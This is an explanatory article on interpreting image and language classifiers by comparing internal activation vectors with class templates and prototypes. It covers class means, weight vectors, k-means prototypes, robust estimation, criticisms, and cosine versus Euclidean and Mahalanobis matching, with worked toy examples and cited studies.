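# Explaining classifier decisions by comparing activations with class templates

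## What comparing activations with a class template means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "horse" or "zebra", or a brain scan "healthy" or "Alzheimer's disease". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which do a long series of calculations using constants that were adjusted during training on labelled examples. They output a label but no explanation of how they computed it. One way to explain a single decision is to record the numbers the network produces internally for that input and compare them with a stored pattern for each class, called the class template. The simplest template is the average of the internal numbers for all the training examples of a class, such as all the horses. The explanation then consists of the class whose template is closest and the places where the input's numbers differ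 from that template.

Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the result. Researchers use "template" for at least three different objects, and a comparison with a template can show what an input resembles without explaining why the classifier made its decision.

### From input to logit

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. A layer's units hold its results, and the list of numbers they produce for one input is the layer's activation vector, h.

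Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, divide the standard convolutional network for images into three parts. An encoder produces one vector for each region of the picture, a pooling step averages those vectors into a single h, and a last linear layer, the classification head, turns h into one score per class. The head stores a weight vector w and a bias b for each class. Its score for the class, the logit, is w·h + b: multiply each activation by the matching weight, add up the products, add the bias. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. (A function named softmax usually turns the logits into probabilities afterwards, but it leaves their order alone.)

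In a toy case with two classes, h has only two numbers. The first unit responds to a four-legged body with a mane, and the second to stripes. For "zebra" the head has w = (0, 1) and b = −3.5; for "horse" it has w = (0, −1) and b = 3.5. A photograph with h = (8, 5) has a zebra logit of 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and a horse logit of −5 + 3.5 = −1.5, so the network predicts zebra. Real networks are much more complicated. The last block of ResNet34, the network in Boubekki and Clemmensen's experiments, has 512 units, and any one of them may not have a meaning a person could name.

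### The procedure in five steps

1. Choose a layer of the trained network.
2. Run labelled samples through the network and record their activation vectors at that layer.
3. Summarise the vectors of each class in a template.
4. Run the new sample through the network and compare its activation vector with every template.
5. Report the nearest template and the main differences between it and the sample.

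In the toy case, suppose the horses average (8, 1) and the zebras average (8, 6). The photograph at (8, 5) is 1 unit from the zebra average and 4 units from the horse average. The explanation would be that the input is closest to "zebra", with slightly less stripe activation than a typical zebra.

Each step can be carried out in different ways. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, developed a version to support doctors who read brain scans with a neural network's help. They passed the training scans of each class through the network and drew a histogram of activations for every unit in the selected layers. They fitted two bell curves to each histogram to find the ranges in which that unit's activation usually falls. They then turned each new scan into a string of ones and zeros recording whether each unit's activation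 fell inside those ranges, and counted the positions at which this string differed from those of known scans. The method shows the doctor the labelled scans whose strings differ least, rather than naming a template as in the last step of the list above.

The method is post-hoc, meaning it works on an already trained network without changing the network or its training.

### Templates before deep learning

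Template matching was in use long before it was applied to activations. In their 2000 review *Statistical Pattern Recognition*, Jain, Duin and Mao count it among the simplest and earliest approaches to recognising patterns. The template was typically a two-dimensional shape, and the program measured its fit to the input, often by correlation, while allowing for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The teaching page *Template Matching* gives a minimal example, in which a program stores a clean "D" and a clean "O", counts the pixels in which a noisy letter agrees with each, and picks the letter with more agreements. This works when the members of a class differ only by added noise. Jain and colleagues point out that rigid templates fail when the imaging process distorts the pattern, the viewpoint changes, or the class itself varies widely. Matching activations instead of pixels assumes that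 the network's earlier layers have already removed much of that variation, so that two horses in different poses end up with similar vectors.

Psychophysicists, who study perception through people's responses to controlled stimuli, assume that an observer has a template and try to infer it from those responses. In *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) had three listeners each label 10,000 noisy recordings as "aba" or "ada". Their model of the listener closely resembles a logit. It takes the scalar product of the sound with a template, adds some internal noise, and gives one answer above a threshold and the other below it. The software adjusted the level of the speech to keep about three answers in four correct, because the method needs the noise to cause some wrong answers. The classic analysis averages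 the noise from all trials that drew one answer and subtracts the average noise from the trials that drew the other. Where the difference is large, the noise influenced the response. Because they had 1,380 combinations of time and frequency to estimate, Varnet and colleagues used a regression that favours smooth templates instead of plain averages. The experiment confirmed the importance of a short glide in the second formant, one of the voice's resonances.

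In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) drew 150,000 samples of pure noise in a feature space from computer vision, converted them into pictures, and asked online workers which ones looked like a car. They then subtracted the average of the remaining noise from the average of the "car" noise. The result showed a blurred vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky, although the noise contained no images of cars. However, a template recovered this way is an unbiased estimate only if the observer applies a linear template, which *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes as a strong assumption.

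### Three objects with one name

**The class mean**, written μ, is the average activation vector of a class's training samples. It describes the class as the network represents it, including features the class shares with similar classes. In the toy example, the means for horses and zebras both have 8 as their first entry because both animals have manes.

**The head's weight vector** w for a class can also be called a class template, because the logit is a dot product with it. Boubekki and Clemmensen make this precise by noting that averaging the regions of an image and then taking the dot product with w gives the same number as taking each region's dot product with w and then averaging. Formally, a standard convolutional classifier therefore already compares every region with one stored vector per class.

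Those stored vectors represent their classes poorly. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine of the angle between template and activation vectors in a ResNet34 on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday photographs (STL10) and bird species (CUB-200). The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two researchers compared the head's weights with the class mean, which is the centre a clustering algorithm finds when limited to one cluster per class.

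| Images | Head weights, own class | Head weights, other classes | Class mean, own class | Class mean, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| STL10 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| CUB-200 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The class means lie much closer to their own samples, and they also have a good deal in common with everybody else's. Training accounts for the difference. It rewards the head for separating the classes, so w has to point towards the side of the space where the class lies, and nothing forces it to run through the middle of the samples. The toy zebra behaves in the same way: the cosine between its weights (0, 1) and its mean (8, 6) is 0.6. For the horse it is even slightly negative, about −0.12, although the head classifies a typical horse correctly with a logit of 2.5 against −2.5. The bias makes up the difference. (Very long training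 can bring the weights into line with the means, once one subtracts the average over all classes; the name for this is neural collapse.)

**The input-dependent template** lives in the space of pixels, not of activations, and it changes from one input to the next. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, derived it for networks whose nonlinear parts consist of straight pieces, ReLU among them; they had already recast deep networks as template-matching machines in *Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The derivation starts from the fact that a ReLU is a switch. For any particular input x, each unit is either on and passes its value along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Once the switches have settled, every layer only multiplies and adds, and a chain of such layers collapses into a single multiplication and a single addition:

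logit for class c = t_c(x)·x + β_c(x)

Here t_c(x) is the template for class c, and β_c(x) combines the network's biases. Both depend on x only through the pattern of switches, so inputs with the same pattern share a template. A single layer of n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns.

In the same network, the templates for one class can point in opposite directions for different inputs. For example, one hidden unit might compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with the class logit equal to twice the first plus the second. For x = (3, 1), only the first unit is on, so the template is (2, −2) and the logit is 6 − 2 = 4. For x = (1, 3), only the second is on, so the template is (−1, 1) and the logit is −1 + 3 = 2.

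In practice, there is no need to track the switches, because t_c(x) equals the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, which standard software computes in one pass. Researchers had been plotting this gradient for years as a saliency map. For networks with smooth nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid, the formula is only a first-order approximation.

The network applies this template exactly, but the template is a weak description of the class. Balestriero and Baraniuk worked out what an idealised network would learn if it were flexible enough to give each training image its own templates, with all images scaled to the same length and a cap on the templates' total size. The best template for the correct class is then a scaled copy of the training image, and the template for every wrong class is a negative copy of that image. A match between an image and a copy of itself reveals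 little about the class. The biases also matter. In their experiments on CIFAR10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network trained with biases and batch normalisation (a rescaling of values between layers) classified 80.6% of test images correctly. Using the template product alone, without β_c(x), the same network got 34.6%. A network trained with neither biases nor batch normalisation reached 76.0% using templates alone, so the product can determine the whole decision, but it did not in an ordinary network of 2018.

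### Resemblance and reason

The five steps for comparing activations with class means directly show which class an input resembles inside the model. People who make this comparison usually want to know something different, which is why the model predicted the class it did.

The photograph at (8, 5) matches the zebra mean exactly in the first unit, the mane, where both values are 8. A list of the strongest points of agreement would therefore put the mane at the top. But both weight vectors have a zero for that unit, so the mane contributes nothing to either logit. Setting its activation to 0 would put the photograph about 8 units away from the zebra mean, a very poor match, but leave the logits at 1.5 and −1.5. Although the resemblance depends on both units, the prediction depends only on the stripe activation, and lowering that from 5 to 3 would change the prediction to horse.

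An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed to reach its decision. The head computes w·h + b, which doesn't include the class mean μ, so comparing activations with class means is a separate calculation. The two may well agree on the class, but possibly for different reasons. A comparison at an earlier layer is even further from the decision, since the remaining layers can amplify a small difference or discard a large one. The psychophysicists' template is in one respect closer to a reason for the decision, because they sort their noise by the observer's response. A class mean sorts samples by their true label, so it includes every feature that tends to occur with the class, whether or not the model uses it to decide.

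Even when a network decides by making comparisons, its strongest matches don't fully explain its decision. ProtoPNet is the best-known design of this sort. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) illustrates the problem with an invented penguin classifier. The network finds a clear royal-penguin beak and what looks like an emperor's yellow neck patch, and its final layer, which weights the matches, outputs "royal penguin". The usual explanation lists only the strongest matches. But knowing only that the beak matched best doesn't rule out two emperor features that matched almost as well and, with the same weight each, would together outweigh the beak. The justification therefore has to include the weaker matches. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) makes the same point about clothing. A red pullover's label may depend partly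 on a match with a red T-shirt, because a further layer combines the matches before the network produces an answer.

The distinction also affects how to interpret tests of these methods. Stano and colleagues scored their method by whether the scans it retrieved came from the same subgroup as the new scan, such as Alzheimer's patients with atrophy around the frontal ventricles, and gave more weight to scans at the top of the list. A high score is good evidence that similar patients produce similar activations, but the score would be just as high if the units behind the match had no influence on the diagnosis.

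## Building a class template from activations

Building a class template means choosing a layer, how to handle different regions of an image, which samples to use, and how to reduce their activations to one or a few vectors. Each choice can change which class is nearest, so two people using the same network and photographs can get different explanations.

### The layer

Early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns that depend more closely on the class. Templates from late layers therefore tend to separate the classes better. Boubekki and Clemmensen tried several depths on the bird photographs of CUB-200, with several templates per class. Templates for the final pooled vector h assigned 78.6% of test images to the right species, against 79.1% for the network's own head. Templates for single regions in the output of the last block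 of layers got 75.2%. Adding the outputs of the two blocks before it lowered accuracy to 52.8%, but matches can then point to smaller parts of the bird, because earlier blocks divide the picture into smaller regions.

The layer also determines what matching inputs have in common. The forum post *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* describes a small network trained to add four-digit numbers. At some stages, the sums with the closest activations have the same digits to add, and at others they have the same carry. The post gives a demonstration without measurements, but it suggests that "the nearest example" is ambiguous unless the layer is named.

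### Regions of the picture

Pooling the vectors of a picture's regions into one vector loses information. Suppose the stripe unit's activations are 10, 0, 0 and 0 in the four regions of one picture, and 2.5 in every region of another. Average pooling gives 2.5 for both, so the template can't distinguish a small, boldly striped patch from faint stripes all over. Max pooling gives 10 for the first and 2.5 for the second, but it would also give 10 for a picture with bold stripes in every region.

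If a network's head takes the averaged vector as input, averaging is the natural choice at the last layer, because any difference it removes there has no effect on the logits. At other layers, the choice between average and maximum pooling seems to matter little. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, built templates for groups of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and assigned new images to them. For a ResNet-18, accuracy averaged over several layers was 41.6% with average pooling and 39.5% with maximum pooling. A VGG-16 did better with maximum pooling (27.5%, against 24.8% with average pooling), and an EfficientNet-B0 did equally well with both.

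Some recent methods skip pooling. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) compresses the vectors from every region of every training image and groups them into clusters. Each cluster's centre represents a recurring pattern, and each image region is labelled with the number of its cluster. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) also uses small patches, but keeps only those with the highest attention scores from the network, so that the templates describe the animal and not the landscape. This filter is statistical, so some patches of habitat can still get through.

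### Which samples, and how many

The builder can sort samples by their true label or by the label the network predicted. The earlier toy example of horses and zebras illustrates the difference. Its network predicts "zebra" when the stripe activation exceeds 3.5. Suppose 90 horses have activations (8, 1), ten horses wearing striped blankets have activations (8, 5), and all 100 zebras have activations (8, 6).

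| Samples in the average | Horse template | Zebra template |
|---|---|---|
| All with that true label | (8, 1.4) | (8, 6) |
| All with that predicted label | (8, 1) | (8, 5.91) |
| Only those the network got right | (8, 1) | (8, 6) |

Sorting activations by true label produces a horse template that describes how the network represents horses. Sorting them by predicted label is better suited to explaining the network's decisions, because the template then describes the images the network classifies as horses. Leaving out misclassified images gives the cleanest templates, but the blanketed horses, which the network misclassifies, then contribute to neither template.

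*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) introduced OpenMax, a method for rejecting images of classes absent from the training data. It builds each class template only from correctly classified training images, which makes sense for that purpose. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) still computes OpenMax templates the same way.

The three options often coincide on training data. Boubekki and Clemmensen's ResNet34 classified 100% of its CUB-200 training images correctly, so there were no errors to include or leave out. It misclassified about one in five test images. Anyone who wants the template to reflect the network's mistakes needs labelled samples from outside the training set.

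If a unit varies around the class average with standard deviation σ, the mean of n samples misses the true average by about σ/√n. Over d such units, the template is off by a distance of about σ√(d/n). With 512 units and σ = 1, this distance is about 7.2 for ten samples and 0.7 for a thousand. A typical new member of the class lies 22.6 from the true average and 23.7 from the ten-sample template, so even that template is usable. But when two classes are close, the small extra distance can be enough to put a sample from a rare class nearer to the other class's template.

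For very large collections, *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) suggests clustering only a subset of the samples. Boubekki and Clemmensen did this and report preliminary results in which performance stayed stable.

### When the mean falls between two clusters

The mean summarizes a class well when its activations form a single cluster, but in many classes they don't. Photographs of flamingos, for example, may divide into close-ups and shots of distant birds standing in water.

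Suppose class A has two equal clusters, at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and all of class B lies at (2, 0). A head that adds the two activations and answers "A" when the sum exceeds 3 classifies every sample correctly, because the sum is 4 for every A sample and 2 for every B sample. The mean of A is (2, 2), where no sample lies. The A samples at (4, 0) are √8 ≈ 2.83 from that mean and only 2.0 from B's, so the comparison assigns them to B and gives the wrong explanation for half of class A.

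One might try using the real sample nearest the mean, which at least guarantees a template that exists. Here every A sample is equally near, so the choice is arbitrary, and either option loses the other half of the class:

| Template for A | Sample (4, 0): distance to A, to B | Sample (0, 4): distance to A, to B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, (2, 2) | 2.83, 2.00 → B | 2.83, 4.47 → A |
| Real sample (4, 0) | 0, 2.00 → A | 5.66, 4.47 → B |
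| Real sample (0, 4) | 5.66, 2.00 → B | 0, 4.47 → A |
| Two prototypes, (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0, 2.00 → A | 0, 4.47 → A |

Using two prototypes fixes this failure. The usual way to find prototypes is to run k-means separately on each class. The algorithm starts with k centres, often samples picked at random. It assigns every sample to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on the starting centres, so people normally run the algorithm several times and keep the solution whose samples lie closest to their centres. KMEx, the method of Gautam and colleagues, also replaces the network's head with these prototypes.

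The centres are still averages. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) calls such averages synthetic, in contrast to methods that keep real training samples. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes that a related algorithm, k-medoids, allows only actual data points as centres. Gautam and colleagues use the synthetic centre in their calculations but show the user the training image closest to it.

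A Gaussian mixture records the shape of each cluster as well as its centre. It models the class as a sum of bell-shaped clouds:

p(h) = λ₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + λₖN(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

λ is each cloud's share of the class, μ is the cloud's centre, and Σ is its covariance, which captures how far each unit varies and which units vary together. For class A, both shares would be 0.5. Dreyer and colleagues fit mixtures to relevance scores instead of activations in their method, PCX. They found that mixtures were better than k-means at assigning new samples and spotting outliers. But a single covariance for 512 units contains 131,328 separate numbers, and they warn that the estimate becomes unstable when data are scarce.

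### An atlas of real cases

Stano and colleagues' method for brain scans compares a new scan's string of ones and zeros with those of individual stored scans, so it needs no class-wide average. They chose two bell curves per unit because the histograms they examined had at most two peaks. Each curve is stored as a share, a centre and a variance, so each pair takes six numbers.

Each unit's two curves then turn its activation v into two bits. A bit is 1 if v lies between μ − σ² and μ + σ² for its curve, and 0 otherwise. If a unit's curves have centres at 1 and 6 and variances of 0.5, an activation of 0.8 becomes 10, 6.3 becomes 01, and 3 becomes 00. Another rule drops curves with low peaks, which keeps the units whose activations are most consistent. The bits of all units together form the scan's code, and the stored codes of the labelled scans form the atlas.

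The formula uses the variance σ² as the half-width of the range, where the standard deviation σ would be usual. With σ = 0.5, the range extends half a standard deviation each way and covers about 38% of the area under the curve, and with σ = 2, it extends two standard deviations and covers about 95%. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant would therefore change the codes, although it adds no information.

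The atlas works well for the two-cluster class. For a class A sample at (4, 0), it retrieves other samples from the same cluster. A sample from outside the class at (4, 4) would look typical in every unit's histogram, because each unit is at 4 for half of class A. But its code would differ in two positions from every code in the atlas.

To test retrieval, Stano and colleagues needed classes with known subgroups, so they made artificial ones by adding textures, such as a chessboard or stripes, to chosen brain regions in scans of cognitively normal people. Each of two classes contained either two or four combinations of texture and region. They gave half a point if the first retrieved scan came from the right subgroup, a quarter if the second did, and so on, up to almost 1.

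With two subgroups per class, the scores were about 0.9 at every layer tested. With four, they were 0.48 and 0.42 for the two classes at the second convolutional layer, and rose to 0.71 and 0.69 at the sixth. (Random retrieval within the class would score about 0.25.) The network classified 99.3% of test scans correctly in both cases, even though it partly mixed up the subgroups. Maps of which regions influenced the output suggest that this mixing depended on the regions the network used. Subgroups formed distinct clusters when it relied on their textured region and overlapped when it didn't. The network is trained to separate classes, not varieties within a class, so a layer can merge two subgroups. If it does, clustering that layer's activations can't recover them.

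### The number of prototypes

Adding a prototype can reduce a sample's distance to its nearest template but never increase it. At the extreme, every training sample is its own prototype. The templates then no longer summarize the dataset, and a match may depend on a single unusual or mislabelled photograph.

Dreyer and colleagues found that, before that point, adding prototypes per class improved the assignment of new samples and the detection of outliers. The prototypes became less stable, meaning that those fitted to different subsets of the data resembled each other less. Faithfulness hardly changed. When they switched off the units that mattered most to the nearest prototype, the logit did not fall significantly further with more prototypes.

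Many researchers simply fix a number. Gautam and colleagues used five per class on most of their datasets and 20 on a collection of faces with only two classes, and remarked that complex classes may need more than others. A rule that Bien and Tibshirani proposed in 2011 lets the number vary. In the account given by the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), it selects training samples as prototypes so as to minimise

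samples no prototype of their class covers + samples that prototypes of other classes cover + λ × number of prototypes

A prototype covers every sample within a set radius. If class A has 50 samples in each of its two clusters and the radius is 1, one prototype at (4, 0) leaves 50 samples uncovered, for a total penalty of 50 + λ, where λ is the penalty for each prototype. Adding a prototype in the other cluster changes the total to 2λ, which is lower if λ is below 50. A third prototype would only add another λ. With a radius of 2.5, the prototype at (4, 0) would also cover class B at (2, 0), and each B sample would add to the penalty.

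Someone still has to choose λ and the radius. Newer methods also require such choices, but in different places. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* picks real samples using persistent homology, a technique that tracks which clusters and gaps in the data persist at increasing distances. The gazelle classifier clusters the patches within each image, then clusters the results across the training set. The data determine how many prototypes each class gets, but the total number is fixed in advance, as is the number of clusters in *Why Does It Look There?*.

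### Wrong labels and shortcut features

An average gives every sample the same weight, including samples that don't belong in the class. If a fifth of the photographs labelled "zebra" are really horses at (8, 1), the zebra mean moves from (8, 6) to (8, 5). A photograph at (8, 5) then matches the mean exactly, and the explanation no longer shows that it has less stripe activation than a typical zebra.

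An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of samples that must be replaced with arbitrary values to push the estimate arbitrarily far off. For the mean it is effectively 0%, since a single sample is enough. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2019) uses an estimator with a breakdown point near 50%, based on the most compact half of the class. In practice, the method computes the mean and covariance of a random half, selects the half of all samples closest to that mean, with distance scaled by the covariance, and then repeats the calculation on the selected half. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

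In one experiment, a DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-10 after a share of the labels had been changed at random. With 20% wrong labels, test accuracy was 81.0% using the network's own head, 85.1% using ordinary class means with a shared covariance, and 86.5% using the robust version of those templates. With 60% wrong labels, the accuracies were 55.4%, 60.1% and 67.7%. Adding templates from earlier layers raised the robust version's accuracy at 60% wrong labels to 75.5%, although late layers generally make better templates. Earlier layers helped here because they turn out much the same whether the labels are clean or noisy.

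The robust estimator can misplace the template when a class has real subgroups. In class A, with a little scatter around each point, the most compact half is essentially one of the two clusters. The estimator would place the template there and treat the other half of the class as errors. Looking for clusters before using the estimator is safer.

Shortcut features affect the class average in proportion to how common they are. Suppose a watermark raises one unit to 10 in 30% of a class's images and leaves it at 0 in the rest. The mean for that unit is 3, a value that no image has, so clean images seem to have too little of the watermark feature and marked images too much. Separate prototypes make the problem easier to see. Dreyer and colleagues found that a grey watermark in Chinese characters was the most characteristic feature of ImageNet's "carton" class. When they allowed more prototypes,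 one represented cats sitting in cartons. Other prototypes exposed wrong labels, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". These prototypes came from relevance scores, so they are evidence that the network used the features, whereas a cluster of plain activations would show only that the features were present.

### Criticisms

Even well-chosen prototypes describe only the majority of samples. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes are rarely enough on their own, and that people also need "criticisms", which are samples that the prototypes represent badly. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, finds both prototypes and criticisms.

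Jitkrittum (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, describes a calculation based on a similarity k(x, y), which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a set of prototypes is twice the average similarity between the prototypes and all the data, minus the average similarity among the prototypes themselves. The first term rewards typical samples and the second penalises duplicates. At each step, the algorithm adds the prototype that raises the score most. Under certain conditions on the similarities, the resulting set achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

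Take 100 samples, with 45 at (4, 0), 45 at (0, 4) and ten at (4, 4), and treat the similarity between different points as 0. Two prototypes from the same large cluster score 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.1. One from each large cluster scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Adding a third at (4, 4) lowers the score to 0.33, because it would give a tenth of the data a third of the prototypes. (*Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) later attached a weight to each prototype, so a small group can have one that counts for less.)

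To find criticisms, the algorithm takes each sample's average similarity to all the data and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. At (4, 0) this gives 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and at (4, 4) it gives 0.10 − 0 = 0.10. The samples with the largest absolute values become criticisms, with an extra term that favours variety among them, so the small group at (4, 4) comes first. The calculation doesn't distinguish a rare variety of the class from a batch of wrong labels, so a person has to look at these ten samples.

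Kim and colleagues applied the method to activation vectors of ImageNet dogs. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. In a pilot study, participants assigned a new picture to one of six groups of animals. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, and 55% with randomly chosen examples. They were quicker with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question against 1.37. The study had four participants, too few to establish that criticisms help.

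## Measuring how well a sample matches a template

The examples so far have mostly used the straight-line distance between two activation vectors to measure a match. Other measures can pick a different class from the same sample and templates. The table lists four common measures, where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and Σ is the covariance, as in the Gaussian mixtures above.

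| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | h·μ | Whether a high value comes from agreement or just from large activations |
| Cosine similarity | h·μ / (‖h‖‖μ‖) | The lengths of both vectors |
| Euclidean distance | ‖h − μ‖ | How much each unit normally varies, and which units vary together |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) | The absolute size of a difference, since only its size relative to the usual spread counts |

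If the units vary independently, the Mahalanobis formula divides the difference in each unit by that unit's standard deviation and then takes the straight-line distance.

### Nearest mean as a linear classifier

The dot product works badly with class means. In the toy example of horses and zebras, an exactly average horse has activations (8, 1). Its dot product with the horse mean is 65, but its dot product with the zebra mean, (8, 6), is 70. The average horse would therefore match zebras better than horses, because the zebra mean is a longer vector.

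Euclidean distance corrects for this. Multiplying out its square gives

‖h − μ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·μ + ‖μ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class is nearest. Dropping it, halving the rest and reversing the sign shows that the nearest class is the one with the largest value of

h·μ − ‖μ‖²/2

This has the same form as a logit, w·h + b, with w = μ and b = −‖μ‖²/2, so the nearest-class-mean rule is a linear classifier. For the average horse, the scores are 65 − 32.5 = 32.5 for horse and 70 − 50 = 20 for zebra, so the rule correctly picks horse. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) derives the same result with both terms doubled, and suggests that such a simple rule works because the earlier layers can learn all the nonlinearity the task requires.

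The derivation also shows which units determine the choice between two classes. The zebra score minus the horse score is 5h₂ − 17.5, where h₂ is the stripe activation. The mane activation has a weight of 8 in both scores, so it cancels out. If its mane activation were zero, the photograph at (8, 5) would match both means poorly but would still be nearer to the zebra mean. How well a sample fits one template and which template fits best can depend on different units, so it helps to report the two results separately.

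### Activation that all classes share

Cosine similarity becomes hard to interpret when every class template has a large activation in the same unit. For example, in a layer whose units can be negative, a sample h = (10, 1) has a cosine of 0.995 with template A = (10, 2) and 0.956 with template B = (10, −2). Both look like excellent matches, even though the second unit has opposite signs in h and B. The first unit contributes about 0.976 to both cosines, while the second adds only about 0.02 for A and subtracts the same amount for B.

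Centring fixes this by subtracting the average over all classes from the sample and each template. If that average is (10, 0), the sample becomes (0, 1), A becomes (0, 2) and B becomes (0, −2), so the sample's cosine is 1 with A and −1 with B. Its Euclidean distances remain 1 to A and 3 to B, because subtracting the same vector from two points doesn't change the difference between them.

Centring can also change which class wins. In *SimpleShot*, Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) trained networks on one set of image classes, then assigned pictures to one of five new classes, using a single labelled example of each as its template. With a ResNet-18 and Euclidean distance, accuracy was 56.1% on the raw activations. Scaling every vector to length 1 raised it to 60.2%, and centring the vectors before scaling raised it to 62.9%. (For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the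 cosine, so the two measures rank templates identically.) With templates averaged from five examples, the three accuracies were 78.6%, 79.9% and 80.0%, so centring added almost nothing to the gain from scaling.

### Units that vary by different amounts

Euclidean distance treats a difference of 1 the same in every unit. Suppose two units have within-class standard deviations of 3 and 0.2, and a sample differs from template A by (3, 0) and from template B by (0, 1). The Euclidean distances are 3 and 1, so B looks closer. But a difference of 3 in the first unit is only one standard deviation, while a difference of 1 in the second is five. The Mahalanobis distances are therefore 1 and 5, which makes A the better match.

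The covariance also accounts for units that rise and fall together. If two units each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, samples that differ from the mean by (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a Euclidean distance of 1.41. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because one of these units is rarely high when the other is low.

If all classes share one covariance, the earlier derivation still works. The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the highest value of

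(Σ⁻¹μ)·h − ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

This is again a linear classifier, with weights Σ⁻¹μ and bias −½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It is linear discriminant analysis for equally common classes. *RanPAC* (2023) applied a related correction to class means from a pretrained image model and found that this brought the weights much closer to those of a trained linear classifier.

With a separate covariance for each class, hᵀΣ⁻¹h no longer cancels, so the boundaries between classes become curved, as Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *FeCAM*. The distances are also harder to compare, because a widely spread class is close to almost everything. For example, suppose that on a single unit one class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 20 and standard deviation 10. A sample at 2 is 2 standard deviations from the first mean and 1.8 from the second, so Mahalanobis distance picks the second class, even though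 the first class's bell curve is about seven times as high at that point. Comparing the heights of the curves avoids this mistake. Goswami and colleagues instead rescale each class's covariance so that every unit has variance 1.

### When a few units dominate

The clearest early evidence that shared activation and unequal variation cause problems in practice came from language models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into contributions from single units and averaged them over random pairs of words. In two layers of XLNet, which has 768 units per layer, one unit contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. In the final layer, that unit's average activation was 180, while the average over all the others was close to 0. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution from any unit was 3%.

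Dominant units also determined which pairs looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one unit from the second-to-last layer of the language model BERT, cosines based on the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant units to zero in the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2 barely changed the models' predictions. In those layers, cosine similarity was mostly measuring something the models hardly used. (The mismatch was smaller in BERT.)

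Centring subtracts each unit's mean, which removes a large average but doesn't change the unit's variance. It brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in most of the models, but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant units also had very high variance. Standardising, which also divides by each unit's standard deviation, worked best overall.

With class templates, dividing by the standard deviation within classes is safer than dividing by the standard deviation of the whole dataset. If a stripe unit has an activation of 1 for horses and 6 for zebras, and the dataset is half horses and half zebras, the unit's overall standard deviation is 2.5 even though its activation never varies within a class. Dividing by 2.5 would shrink the influence of the one unit that separates the two animals.

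Cosine does nearly as well as the best alternative in some language models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models, using the rank correlation between each measure's scores for sentence pairs and the labels in seven datasets. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. In the ten models where no single unit held more than 1% of the total variance, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, the average gain was 0.055. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one unit and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

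Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine affected models, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. In the ten other models, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse because those directions carried useful information. The study didn't test class templates, but its diagnostic, the share of the variance held by the most variable unit, takes so little compute that it can be run on any layer.

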